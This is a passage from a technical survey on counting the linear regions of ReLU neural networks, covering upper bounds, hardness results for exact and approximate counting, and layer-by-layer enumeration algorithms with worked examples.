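Serra and colleagues also account for inactive neurons. An inactive neuron outputs zero throughout a region, so its output doesn't vary with the input there. If only two neurons of a layer are active, the layer's outputs vary in at most two dimensions, even if the layer has 50 neurons. The vectors perpendicular to the next layer's hyperplanes then span at most two dimensions, so the hyperplanes divide the region into at most R(nₖ₊₁, 2) parts. Later layers can't restore the lost dimensions. If no neuron in a layer is active, later layers can't divide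 the region.

Turning this into a bound requires knowing how many regions have few active neurons. There are C(n, j) ways to choose j inactive neurons out of n, so at most C(n, j) regions have exactly j inactive neurons. If the layer's inputs vary in r dimensions, it makes at most R(n, r) regions. The upper bound assumes the worst case, in which these regions have as many active neurons as possible. That means one region with no inactive neurons, n regions with one, and so on up to C(n, r) regions with r, which adds up to exactly R(n, r).

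Now let Bₖ(r) be the largest number of parts that layers k to m can make from a region on which the inputs to layer k vary in r dimensions. The bound is B₁(d), where Bₖ(r) is the sum, for j from 0 to the smaller of r and nₖ, of

C(nₖ, j) × Bₖ₊₁(min(r, nₖ − j)),

and Bₘ₊₁ is 1 because no layers remain.

The three-neuron network from the first section has two inputs, two neurons in its first layer and one in its second. The simple bound is 2³ = 8, and the product is R(2, 2) × R(1, 1) = 4 × 2 = 8. In Serra and colleagues' bound, the first layer contributes one region with no inactive neurons, two with one inactive and one with both inactive. The last neuron can cut each of the first three regions in two, but not the region where both first-layer neurons are inactive. The total is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, which is the network's actual number of regions.

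The table compares the bounds for several architectures. The column "Attainable" gives the best lower bound from the constructions above, except for the three-neuron network, where the number is exact. A dash means the constructions don't apply because a layer has fewer neurons than inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | One layer with the same number of neurons | Attainable | 2ᴺ | Product over layers | Serra and colleagues |
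|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 37 | 44 | 256 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 6, 6 | 79 | 352 | 4,096 | 484 | 484 |
| 4 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 679,121 | 6.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹³ |
| 784 | 5, 17 | 4,194,304 | – | 4,194,304 | 300,864 | 35,443 |
| 784 | 17, 5 | 4,194,304 | – | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 | 4,185,195 |

Counting inactive neurons makes no difference when every layer has at least 2d neurons, because each term of the sum has at most d inactive neurons in each layer, which leaves at least d active. The refinement therefore matters mostly for networks with many inputs.

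The last two rows have the same 22 neurons in opposite orders, but their bounds differ by a factor of more than 100. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. A narrow layer restricts every layer after it, so it limits the number of regions much more near the input than near the output. When they trained small MNIST networks with 22 neurons in two layers and counted the regions, they found a similar asymmetry. Huchette and colleagues report that skip connections remove the bottleneck because a layer's input still reaches later layers when that layer's neurons are inactive.

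Depth can reduce the maximum number of regions. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer of N neurons reaches 2ᴺ regions, more than any deeper network with the same number of neurons. For 784 inputs and two layers of 50 neurons, the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is about 54% of 2¹⁰⁰. They prove that, for layers of equal width, this ratio falls towards zero as the number of layers grows, if the number of inputs grows with it. The usual claim that deep networks have exponentially more regions than shallow ones therefore applies when there are few inputs compared with neurons.

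All these upper bounds also hold for affine pieces, by the chain of inequalities in the previous section. The lower bounds of Montúfar and colleagues are for closed connected regions, so they also hold for affine pieces and activation regions.

### A small network that stays below its bound

The bound of Serra and colleagues is exact for networks with a single layer, and for networks with one input if each layer has at least three neurons. In other cases it can be too high. Gaines and Bi draw a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer's three lines form a triangle and divide the plane into seven regions. The last neuron's boundary is a closed loop around the triangle that cuts each of the other six regions in two, giving 13 in total. A fourth straight line could cut at most four regions.

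The bound for this architecture is 14, but no choice of weights reaches it, because the last neuron cannot cut all seven regions. Three lines in general position produce seven of the eight possible activation patterns, and the missing one is the opposite of the triangle's pattern. If some region has all three first-layer neurons inactive, the last neuron cannot cut that region. Otherwise, all three are active in the triangle.

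Suppose the three neurons whose lines form the triangle are all active inside it. Beyond each corner lies a region where only one of them is active. There, the last neuron's preactivation varies linearly with the active neuron's output and equals the bias when that output is zero. To switch in that region, the preactivation must reach zero only beyond the corner, so at the corner it must still have the same sign as the bias. If the last neuron switches beyond all three corners, its preactivation has the same sign at each corner and, being affine on the triangle, throughout the triangle. Its boundary then misses the triangle, so it can split at most six of the seven regions, and the maximum is 13. If the lines are not in general position, they make at most six regions, which the last neuron can at most double to 12.

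### Sharper bounds and newer results

Several refinements reduce the bound further by using more information. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018), by Hinz and van de Geer, keeps a histogram of how many regions have outputs of each dimension and updates it layer by layer, which gives a procedure instead of a closed formula. In 2023, Cai and colleagues proposed a recursive bound that accounts for which weights are zero, so it can show how pruning a network (deleting some of its connections) affects the maximum. Serra and colleagues' formula also gives a tighter bound when a layer's weight matrix has low rank, because the rank limits the number of dimensions in which the layer can cut its input space.

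Recent work has mostly turned to growth rates and other architectures. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, study how many affine pieces a ReLU network can have with at most P weights and biases, distributed freely over m hidden layers. For fixed d and m, they prove that the maximum grows like P to the power d⌈m/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor that depends on d and m.

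The exponent contains m/2 because only about half the layers can be wide. Two neighbouring layers of widths a and b have ab weights between them, so a network with P parameters cannot have both widths close to P. One good arrangement alternates layers whose width is proportional to P with layers of a fixed width of at least d. Each wide layer multiplies the number of regions by a factor of order Pᵈ. With two inputs, for example, the maximum grows like P² for one or two hidden layers and like P⁴ for three or four. Adding a second hidden layer can therefore change the constant but not the growth rate.

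Su and Liu's paper is mainly about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable function on every connection. If those functions are piecewise linear, the maximum number of regions grows like P to the power dm, because parameters can be used to add corners to each connection's function instead of adding neurons. In other work from 2026, they study transformers in the limit where each attention head selects a single position instead of averaging over many. This removes the softmax averaging that prevents ordinary transformers from having a finite list of linear regions. With fixed width and depth, the maximum number of regions then grows like a power of the input length.

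Growth rates help compare architectures, but they leave out the constants needed to estimate the number of regions in a particular network. The finite bounds in the table are more useful for that.

### Using a bound to plan a list

If the upper bound is small, a full list is feasible. A network with 4 inputs and one layer of 16 neurons has at most 2,517 regions, whatever its weights. A large upper bound does not show that a full list is infeasible. For four layers of 16 neurons, the table shows that some weights produce at least 6.1 × 10¹¹ regions and none produce more than 4.0 × 10¹³, but a given network with this architecture may have far fewer. For example, the ten-layer tent network has 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. Changing the weight −4 to 0 in every layer keeps the same architecture but makes the output 2¹⁰x, which has only one piece on that interval.

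*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that deep networks with random weights have, on average, far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible. So a network with an upper bound of 10¹³ may still have few enough regions to list, and a lower bound on the maximum doesn't predict how many it has.

The first layer is the exception, because its number of regions over the whole input space is the same for almost all weights. An image network with 784 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons has at least 2¹⁰⁰ activation regions, so listing all of them is impossible. Anyone planning to list regions would have to choose a smaller domain, such as a plane through a few images or a small box around one image.

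Knowing the weights and the domain can improve the estimate before any regions are listed. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), by Serra and Ramalingam, uses the weights to find neurons that cannot switch, and to bound how many neurons can be active in one layer given the number active in the layer before. A neuron that is always active or always inactive on the domain adds no boundary there. For example, in the box where x and y run from −½ to ½, the last neuron of the three-neuron network has a preactivation of at most ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so it is never active. Only the two first-layer neurons can switch, so the bound falls from 7 to R(2, 2) = 4, which matches the earlier count for that box.

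## How hard exact counting is in the worst case

The bounds in the previous section can leave the number of regions of a given network uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Ideally, a program would compute the exact number from the weights without listing the regions. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to believe that no such program is fast on every network.

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the number of bits needed to write down the network, whose weights are fractions. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. It is #P-hard (read "sharp P") if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for counting the valid proofs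 for any problem in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard or #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

### One hidden layer

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one affine piece is easy. Each neuron puts a crease in the output along its hyperplane, but creases on the same hyperplane can cancel. Stargalla and colleagues therefore group the neurons by hyperplane. Within a group, the preactivation of neuron i is cᵢ times that of the first neuron. The slope changes across the hyperplane in proportion to the sum of aᵢ|cᵢ| over the group, where aᵢ is the outgoing weight of neuron i. The network has a single affine piece exactly when this sum is zero for every group. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the sum is 1 − 1 = 0.

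Counting the linear regions of a ReLU network exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. The proof starts from the problem of counting the cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides the space, which Linial had shown to be #P-hard. Stargalla and colleagues turn any such set into a network with one neuron per hyperplane, whose output is the sum of ReLU(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is a normal vector of the i-th hyperplane. They choose the sign of each wᵢ so that some point x* activates every neuron.

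With this choice of signs, every pattern occupies a region with an interior, rather than only a line or a point. If an input lies on some of the hyperplanes, a small step directly away from x* makes the corresponding preactivations negative and leaves the active neurons active, so the pattern stays the same.

No two cells share a formula either. On each cell, the output is the sum of wᵢ·x over the active neurons. For any two cells, let y be a point inside the first. At y, the neurons active only in the first cell have positive preactivations and those active only in the second have negative ones, so the first cell's formula gives a larger value than the second's. All six definitions therefore give the number of cells, and a fast algorithm for counting regions would also count cells quickly.

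Linial's own proof counts the ways to put a direction on every edge of a graph without creating a cycle. Each edge between nodes i and j becomes the hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ, and a cell determines which of the two numbers is larger. For a triangle, the corresponding network is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃).

It has six regions, one for each way to order three numbers. These orderings correspond to six of the eight ways to direct the edges of a triangle, and the other two ways form directed cycles.

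The classical formula R(n, d) doesn't apply to such networks because it requires general position. The three planes of the triangle network all contain the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃, so they form six regions instead of R(3, 3) = 8. With one hidden layer, exact counting is therefore hard only for exceptional weights, though pruning or rounding a network could produce them. No one knows whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count for such weights to within a polynomial factor.

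### Two hidden layers: a network that tests a logical formula

For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one affine piece is NP-complete. The proof uses SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂".

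Stargalla and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The 2ᵈ possible assignments of d variables are then the corners of a cube. For every clause, one first-layer neuron computes a penalty. It starts from 1, subtracts xⱼ for each plain variable and 1 − xⱼ for each negated one, and applies ReLU. At a corner of the cube, the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. A single neuron in the second layer computes

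ReLU(ε − total penalty)

for a small positive number ε. At the corners, its output is ε if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.

Between the corners this first attempt fails. Consider the formula with the four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or not x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂". It has no solution, because each assignment violates one clause. At the point (½, ½), however, every penalty is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so the output is ε. The network has several pieces although the formula is unsatisfiable. (Stargalla and colleagues print this example without the fourth clause, which makes it satisfiable by x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. Their argument doesn't depend on it.)

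The remedy is a correction term T(x) that is zero at the corners and negative everywhere else. For each input, it subtracts the distance from xⱼ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Four first-layer neurons per input suffice, because this contribution equals

−ReLU(−xⱼ) − ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(2xⱼ − 1) − ReLU(2xⱼ − 2).

The corrected network computes

f(x) = ReLU(ε + T(x) − total penalty), with ε = 1/(d + 1).

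The table follows the example, where d = 2 and ε = ⅓. The last column shows the corrected network after removing the clause "x₁ or not x₂".

| Input | Total penalty, four clauses | T | Output without T | Output with T | Output with T, three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
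| (½, ½) | 0 | −1 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

For an unsatisfiable formula, the corrected network outputs zero at every input, including those between the corners. If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then T is at most −ε, which cancels the ε in the network's expression. Any other input lies within ε of a corner in every coordinate. That corner violates some clause, whose penalty there is 1. The clause contains at most d variables, and each differs from its value at the corner by at most ε, so the penalty is still at least 1 − dε = ε and the output is again zero.

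If the formula has a solution, the output is ε at the corresponding corner and zero far from the cube. No single affine function does both, so there are at least two affine pieces. An extra piece anywhere in the input space therefore means that a solution exists, and a program that could always tell one piece from several would solve SAT. In the three-clause example, the bump around (0, 1) has six pieces, and the surrounding zero piece brings the total to seven.

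The result holds for the four definitions that depend only on the function. Deciding whether there is more than one activation region is trivial, because there is whenever any first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. The SAT network has at least 4ᵈ activation regions whether or not the formula has a solution, because the correction term alone cuts each coordinate at 0, ½ and 1. Finding regions in this network is easy, but it is hard to decide whether the network computes a function other than zero on any of them. Counting activation regions exactly remains #P-hard for deeper networks, because extra layers can pass on the output of a one-layer network without adding regions.

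Unlike the one-layer result, this one does not depend on coincidences among the weights, so adding a little random noise to them doesn't make the problem easier. To see this, suppose we replace ε by ε/2 in the definition of f and keep the rest of the argument. For an unsatisfiable formula, the last neuron's preactivation is then at most −ε/2 everywhere, and it falls steadily far from the cube, so small enough changes to all the weights cannot make it positive. For a satisfiable formula, small enough changes cannot flatten the bump at a solution.

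Wang had proved a weaker version in 2022, that deciding whether a network has more than K regions is NP-hard for any fixed K. Wang's construction takes the minimum of d + 1 terms, and the best known way to compute this minimum needs depth that grows like log d. The result therefore left open whether the problem is easier for networks of fixed depth. Stargalla and colleagues extend their two-layer result to every fixed K and every fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. To raise the threshold, they add a K-piece function of x₁ whose creases lie away from the bumps.

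The two-layer result also has a shorter proof. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a one-hidden-layer network without biases ever has a positive output. Applying one more ReLU to that output gives a two-layer network that is zero everywhere exactly when the answer is no. The advantage of the SAT construction is that its nonzero pieces are all bounded and in known places, so we can control how many there are.

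### Estimates with a guarantee are hard too

For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to approximate the count with even a very rough guarantee, again for the four function-based definitions. This matters because an approximate count would often be good enough for planning. The number of pieces in a bump of the SAT network depends on the clauses, so the proof first makes all the bumps alike by taking the minimum of f and a second function, ReLU(δ + T(x)), where δ is much smaller than ε. Near a solution, the second function is smaller than f and has exactly 2ᵈ nonzero pieces. Near every other corner, f is zero, so the minimum is also zero.

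A formula with k solutions then gives a network with exactly 1 + k·2ᵈ affine pieces. With no solution the count is 1, and with any solution it is at least 1 + 2ᵈ, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. An algorithm that never overestimates, and never underestimates by a factor of 2ᵈ + 1 or more, could tell these cases apart, so guaranteeing such an estimate is NP-hard. A randomised polynomial-time method that gets within any chosen percentage of the true count with high probability would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers expect.

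For two hidden layers, the proof instead places k copies of the SAT network side by side, each with its own inputs, and adds their outputs. If the SAT formula has a solution, each copy's output can be zero or nonzero independently of the others, so the combined network computes at least 2ᵏ different linear formulas, compared with only one if there is no solution. With enough copies, this gap means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the count within a factor of 2 to the power dᵃ, for any fixed a below 1, unless P = NP.

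Neither argument works for activation regions, and it is open whether approximating their number is NP-hard.

### Testing whether two networks are equal

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, and checking whether they do is closely related to counting linear regions. Running both networks side by side and subtracting their outputs gives another ReLU network, which is zero everywhere exactly when the two compute the same function.

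For one hidden layer, this gives a polynomial-time test. The test first checks that all creases of the difference cancel, so that the difference is affine. It then evaluates the difference at d + 1 points that do not lie in a common hyperplane. If the difference is zero at all of them, it is zero everywhere.

Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers, which means that deciding whether they differ is NP-complete. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by comparing the SAT network with a network that always outputs zero. An activation pattern is a short proof that two networks differ if its region has an interior and the networks' formulas disagree on it. No comparably short proof of equality is known in general.

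*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that deciding whether two networks agree up to a tolerance on a given set of inputs is coNP-complete. The aim was to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found a gap in the proof that the problem is in coNP. That proof used an input on which the networks disagree by more than the tolerance as the short proof of a difference. The repair is to supply an activation pattern instead and find the input with a linear program.

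Testing whether two networks compute the same function can be easier for special classes of networks. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a polynomial-time test for what they call three-layer bottleneck networks, which have two hidden layers, provided the weights are generic. The test uses their description of all the weights that produce a given function. Those weights can differ in the order of neurons within a layer, in the scaling of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and in ways that appear only when one layer feeds into another.

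### Bounds on time and memory

NP-hardness alone would allow a running time such as 2 to the power √d, which is manageable for quite large d. The exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, rules this out. It is the assumption that solving SAT formulas with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Since the SAT network has exactly one input per variable, Stargalla and colleagues conclude that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm can count affine pieces in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than d. The same limit applies even to deciding whether there is more than one piece, for every fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards.

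Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can count activation regions using memory polynomial in the size of the network. It goes through all 2ᴺ activation patterns of the N neurons, tests each with linear programs, and keeps only a running total.

Counting affine regions, meaning distinct formulas, takes more care because storing every formula already seen could take exponential memory. Stargalla and colleagues avoid storing them. They bound the number of digits that any coefficient can have, go through every possible formula within that bound, and for each one search all the patterns for a region where it applies. This saves memory but is too slow to be practical. For affine pieces, the best known guarantee is exponential time, from Wang's algorithm with the facet rule for merging. For convex regions, it is unclear whether any finite algorithm exists, since there are infinitely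 many ways to subdivide the space.

### What the hardness results leave open

All these theorems concern the worst case as networks grow, and the hard examples need many inputs or many layers. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, counting takes polynomial time, but this is practical only when both are very small. By the product bound, a network with d inputs and m hidden layers of width n has at most on the order of nᵐᵈ activation regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that an algorithm can list them in roughly that time. With two inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, the product bound is 5,051², or about 26 million regions, and doubling the width multiplies it by about 16. With ten inputs, the bound for the same two layers is about 4 × 10²⁶.

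A better algorithm is unlikely to remove d from the exponent of the running time. Froese and colleagues show, under the exponential time hypothesis, that the exponent must grow in proportion to d for questions such as whether the output is ever positive, even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this kind of hardness carries over to counting affine pieces in networks with two or more hidden layers.

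The number of layers has to stay small as well. Froese and colleagues prove that, with unlimited depth, deciding whether a network computes anything other than zero is NP-hard even with a single input. Each layer of their network splits off one digit of the input, and the digits specify which variables of a formula are true, so one real number can represent any assignment.

Another way around the hardness is to let the running time grow with the number of regions. An algorithm is output-sensitive if its running time is at most the number of items it lists times a polynomial in the size of the network. Such algorithms exist for activation regions. They can start in one region, use linear programs to find its facets, and cross each facet into the next region. They don't contradict the hardness results, because on the SAT network they have to visit at least 4ᵈ regions, which takes exponential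 time.

An output-sensitive algorithm for listing affine pieces would solve SAT in polynomial time. The network built from an unsatisfiable formula has only one piece, so the algorithm would finish within a known polynomial time. If it ran longer or found a second piece, the formula would have a solution. Finding the affine pieces will therefore probably require listing the activation regions first and then merging them, even when there are few pieces.

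Whether listing is practical for a particular network therefore depends on how many activation regions it actually has. At a hundred regions per second, listing a million regions takes less than three hours, but listing 4.0 × 10¹³, the earlier upper bound for four layers of 16 neurons, would take about 13,000 years. Since the number is usually unknown beforehand, the practical approach is to run the algorithm with a time limit. If it stops early, the number of regions found is a lower bound on the total.

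## Listing regions layer by layer

Testing every string of N bits means solving linear programs for 2ᴺ strings, even if the network has few regions. The tree method avoids most of this work by building the regions one layer at a time and dropping a string as soon as no input can produce its first few bits.

### The region tree

The root of the tree is the input domain. The first layer's hyperplanes cut the domain into regions, which are the root's children. The first layer is affine inside each child, so the second layer's neurons cut that child along hyperplanes into children of its own. The same happens at every later layer, so the algorithm only has to handle flat boundaries within each region.

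After the last hidden layer, the leaves of the tree are the activation regions of the whole network. Froese and colleagues prove this by induction. If the list is complete after k − 1 layers, then every region after k layers is the part of one listed region that lies in one cell of layer k's hyperplanes. Listing the cells inside every listed region therefore gives every region after k layers.

Children of different parents never overlap, because the parents share at most boundary points. A program therefore doesn't need to compare each new region with those it has already found, and several processors can work on different parents without exchanging data.

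### Depth-first search with linear programs

The procedure below fixes one neuron at a time and follows each branch to the end before starting the next. It uses the matrices from the first section, so layer k − 1 outputs Mx + c on the current region. The network has m hidden layers, and layer k has width nₖ.

```
SEARCH(k, i, pattern, P, M, c)
    if i > nₖ:                          # layer k is complete
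        D ← diagonal matrix of layer k's bits
        M, c ← D Wₖ M,  D (Wₖ c + bₖ)
        k, i ← k + 1, 1
        if k > m:                       # all hidden layers are complete
            output pattern, P, Wₘ₊₁ M, Wₘ₊₁ c + bₘ₊₁
            return
    z(x) ← entry i of Wₖ (M x + c) + bₖ
    for each choice of (1, "z(x) ≥ 0") and (0, "z(x) ≤ 0"):
        Q ← P with the chosen inequality added
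        if an LP finds that Q has an interior:
            SEARCH(k, i + 1, pattern with the bit added, Q, M, c)
```

The search starts with k = i = 1, an empty pattern, the domain's inequalities as P, the identity matrix as M and zero as c.

The LP maximises a number s, capped at 1, such that every inequality in Q holds with at least s to spare. If the maximum is positive, Q has an interior. The maximum must be positive because the inequalities still have a solution when a hyperplane touches a region only at a corner. If z(x) is zero throughout the region, the neuron counts as inactive, and the program should set its bit to 0 without running the LP.

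For the three-neuron network ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1), the first two steps produce the four quadrants of the plane. The third neuron then divides three of them in two.

| First-layer bits | Quadrant | Third preactivation | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | x + y − 1 | 111, 110 |
| 10 | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | x − 1 | 101, 100 |
| 01 | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | y − 1 | 011, 010 |
| 00 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −1 | 000 |

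In the last quadrant, the search drops the branch for the impossible string 001, which leaves 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 regions.

This small search takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 LPs, more than the eight needed to test every string directly. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues halve the number in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) by storing one point from each region, called a witness point. The sign of the next preactivation at the witness point identifies one side of the hyperplane that the region occupies, so only the other side needs an LP. If that LP has a solution, the solution becomes the witness point for the new branch. The example then takes seven LPs.

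The search's advantage grows with the size of the network. For one layer of 16 neurons with 4 inputs, the search with witness points finds all 2,517 regions using 6,884 LPs, whereas testing every string would take 65,536.

In general, the number of LPs is at most N times the number of regions. When a hyperplane cuts a region, part of the region always remains on at least one side, so every branch that survives a test leads to at least one finished region. Each of the N steps therefore has no more surviving branches than there are regions in the final list, which makes the search output-sensitive. The search also needs little memory, since it keeps only the current branch and can write each region to disk as soon as it is found. If it runs out of time, the regions already written are still correct.

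### Running the search on random and trained networks

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) solves one linear program per step to check whether the next neuron's hyperplane meets the current region. If it does, the search follows both sides. Otherwise the search moves on to the next neuron with the region unchanged. The published pseudocode writes a 0 for a neuron whose hyperplane misses the region. This is enough to count the regions of a single layer, but the next layer's formula depends on whether that neuron is active, so a program for deep networks must also record which side of the hyperplane the region is on.

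The experiments compare the search with random sampling, which draws inputs and counts the different patterns they produce. Both methods had the same running time, and the networks had one hidden layer with random weights.

| Inputs | Neurons | Regions found by the search | Regions found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1,107 | 866 |
| 4 | 128 | 4,271 | 3,288 |
| 8 | 64 | 8,396 | 2,875 |
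| 8 | 128 | 386,566 | 136,748 |

With two inputs and 128 neurons, both methods found the same 127 regions. With four inputs, sampling found a little over three quarters of the regions, and with eight inputs it found about a third. Random sampling is most likely to miss small regions, and the time needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The counts presumably cover only a bounded part of the input space, because 64 hyperplanes in general position divide all of four-dimensional space into 679,121 regions.

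Drammis and colleagues ran the search on networks with two hidden layers, trained to classify images from 15 classes of EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that includes handwritten letters. Both hidden layers had 11, 13 or 15 neurons, and the images had 14 × 14, 21 × 21 or 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 196, 441 or 784 inputs. For each of the nine combinations of width and image size, they trained three networks and listed every region in the box where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

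The largest lists contained over a hundred million regions. They can only have come from the networks with two layers of 15 neurons, because the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is about 39 million regions for two layers of 13. For two layers of 15, the bound is about 614 million, so these networks came within a factor of about six of it.

The program tests all 2ⁿ¹ patterns of the first layer and uses the witness-point search for later layers. Testing every pattern wastes little time if the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, because nearly all the patterns then usually occur. A master process puts the patterns in a queue. Each worker takes one, tests it with an LP, lists all the regions below it in the tree, and then takes another.

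A shared queue works better than giving each worker a fixed share, because the tasks differ in length. In one network with 441 inputs and two layers of 15 neurons, a task took 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Its 32,768 tasks add up to about 16 days of computation, or about four hours when 99 workers share them evenly. Tasks with many active first-layer neurons took the longest, as the reasoning behind Serra and colleagues' upper bound suggests.

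Running time grew in proportion to the number of regions. Adding two neurons to each layer increased both about tenfold, while larger images had less effect. On the smallest networks, a run with 99 workers was about a hundred times faster than a serial run. Drammis and colleagues prove a bound on the total work, but their formula for how long the slowest task takes relies on a curve fitted to these experiments, so it may not hold for other networks.

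They implemented the method only for first layers no wider than the input. With a wider first layer, most of the 2ⁿ¹ patterns are impossible, so most tasks in the queue would be empty. They outline two alternatives for this case. In one, the master process runs the ordinary search on the first layer until there is one partial pattern per worker, and each worker then completes its own. The other uses reverse search, an older algorithm by Avis and Fukuda that moves between neighbouring cells. Both handle the deeper layers as before.

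### Exact slices in one and two dimensions

On a low-dimensional slice of the input space, the tree method needs no linear programs. Along a line segment, each region is an interval. On each interval, every neuron in the next layer has an affine preactivation, which has at most one zero unless it is constant. The algorithm computes these zeros, sorts them and splits the interval at them. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) lists regions this way along line segments, but in two or more dimensions it crosses from region to region instead.

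Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, use the tree method in two dimensions. The user chooses a polygon in the input space, for instance in the plane through three images. Inside each region found so far, the neurons of the next layer switch along straight lines, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. It computes every point where two of these lines cross inside the region, or where a line meets the region's edge.
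2. It sorts the points on each line and joins neighbours, which produces a network of short edges.
3. Starting from an edge on the boundary, it looks for the shortest path from one end of the edge back to the other. The edge and the path together enclose one new region.
4. It repeats the search from the other edges. Each interior edge serves twice, once for the region on either side.

The algorithm then computes the affine function on each new region and moves to the next layer. With n lines, there are at most on the order of n² crossings and n² new regions.

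Humayun and colleagues describe the path search as heuristic. In some planar graphs, the shortest loop through an edge encloses more than one region, so it would be safer to trace each region by taking the sharpest turn in the same direction at every crossing.

The method can handle very large input dimensions because all the geometry takes place in the plane. The runs below used a machine with eight GPUs (graphics processors) with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

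| Network | Regions in the slice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One random layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Convolutional network that separates two breeds of cat, three slices | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes |

The VGG16 run is much slower per region because the matrices of its convolutional layers are huge. Solving for the crossings requires double precision, which increases memory use. Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers with average pooling and strided convolutions, so the result describes a modified VGG16, although the method also covers max-pooling in principle.

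The list of regions on a slice is exact, but it includes only those that meet the chosen polygon. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

### Cutting edges instead of regions

In three or more dimensions, cutting each region separately repeats a lot of work. When a new neuron's boundary crosses an edge (a line segment where several regions meet), the program computes the crossing again for every region around that edge. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ such regions if the boundaries are in general position, so with eight inputs the program does the same calculation up to 128 times.

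Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids this by storing only vertices and edges. Each has a list of signs, with one entry per neuron: + for a positive preactivation, − for a negative one and 0 if the vertex or edge lies on the neuron's boundary. For each new neuron, the algorithm

1. computes the neuron's preactivation at every vertex,
2. records the signs,
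3. finds the edges whose two ends have opposite signs,
4. splits each of those edges where the preactivation is zero, and
5. joins the new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

The preactivation is affine along each edge, so step 4 needs only interpolation. If it is z₁ > 0 at one end, v₁, and z₂ < 0 at the other, v₂, the new vertex is

(z₁v₂ − z₂v₁) / (z₁ − z₂).

In step 5, the algorithm replaces one zero at a time in an edge's sign list with + or −, which gives the sign lists of the faces that meet at that edge. The new boundary enters each face it cuts once and leaves it once, so the algorithm finds that face from exactly two of the split edges. The new edge joins the new vertices on those two edges.

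In the three-neuron network, take the box where x and y run from −2 to 2. The two first-layer lines divide it into four squares with 9 vertices and 12 edges. The third preactivation is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (0, 2), so the edge between them splits at (0, 1). Three other edges split at (1, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Joining the new vertices across three of the squares adds three edges, including the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). There are now 13 vertices and 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 edges. Euler's formula for a divided polygon gives 19 − 13 + 1 = 7 regions, as expected.

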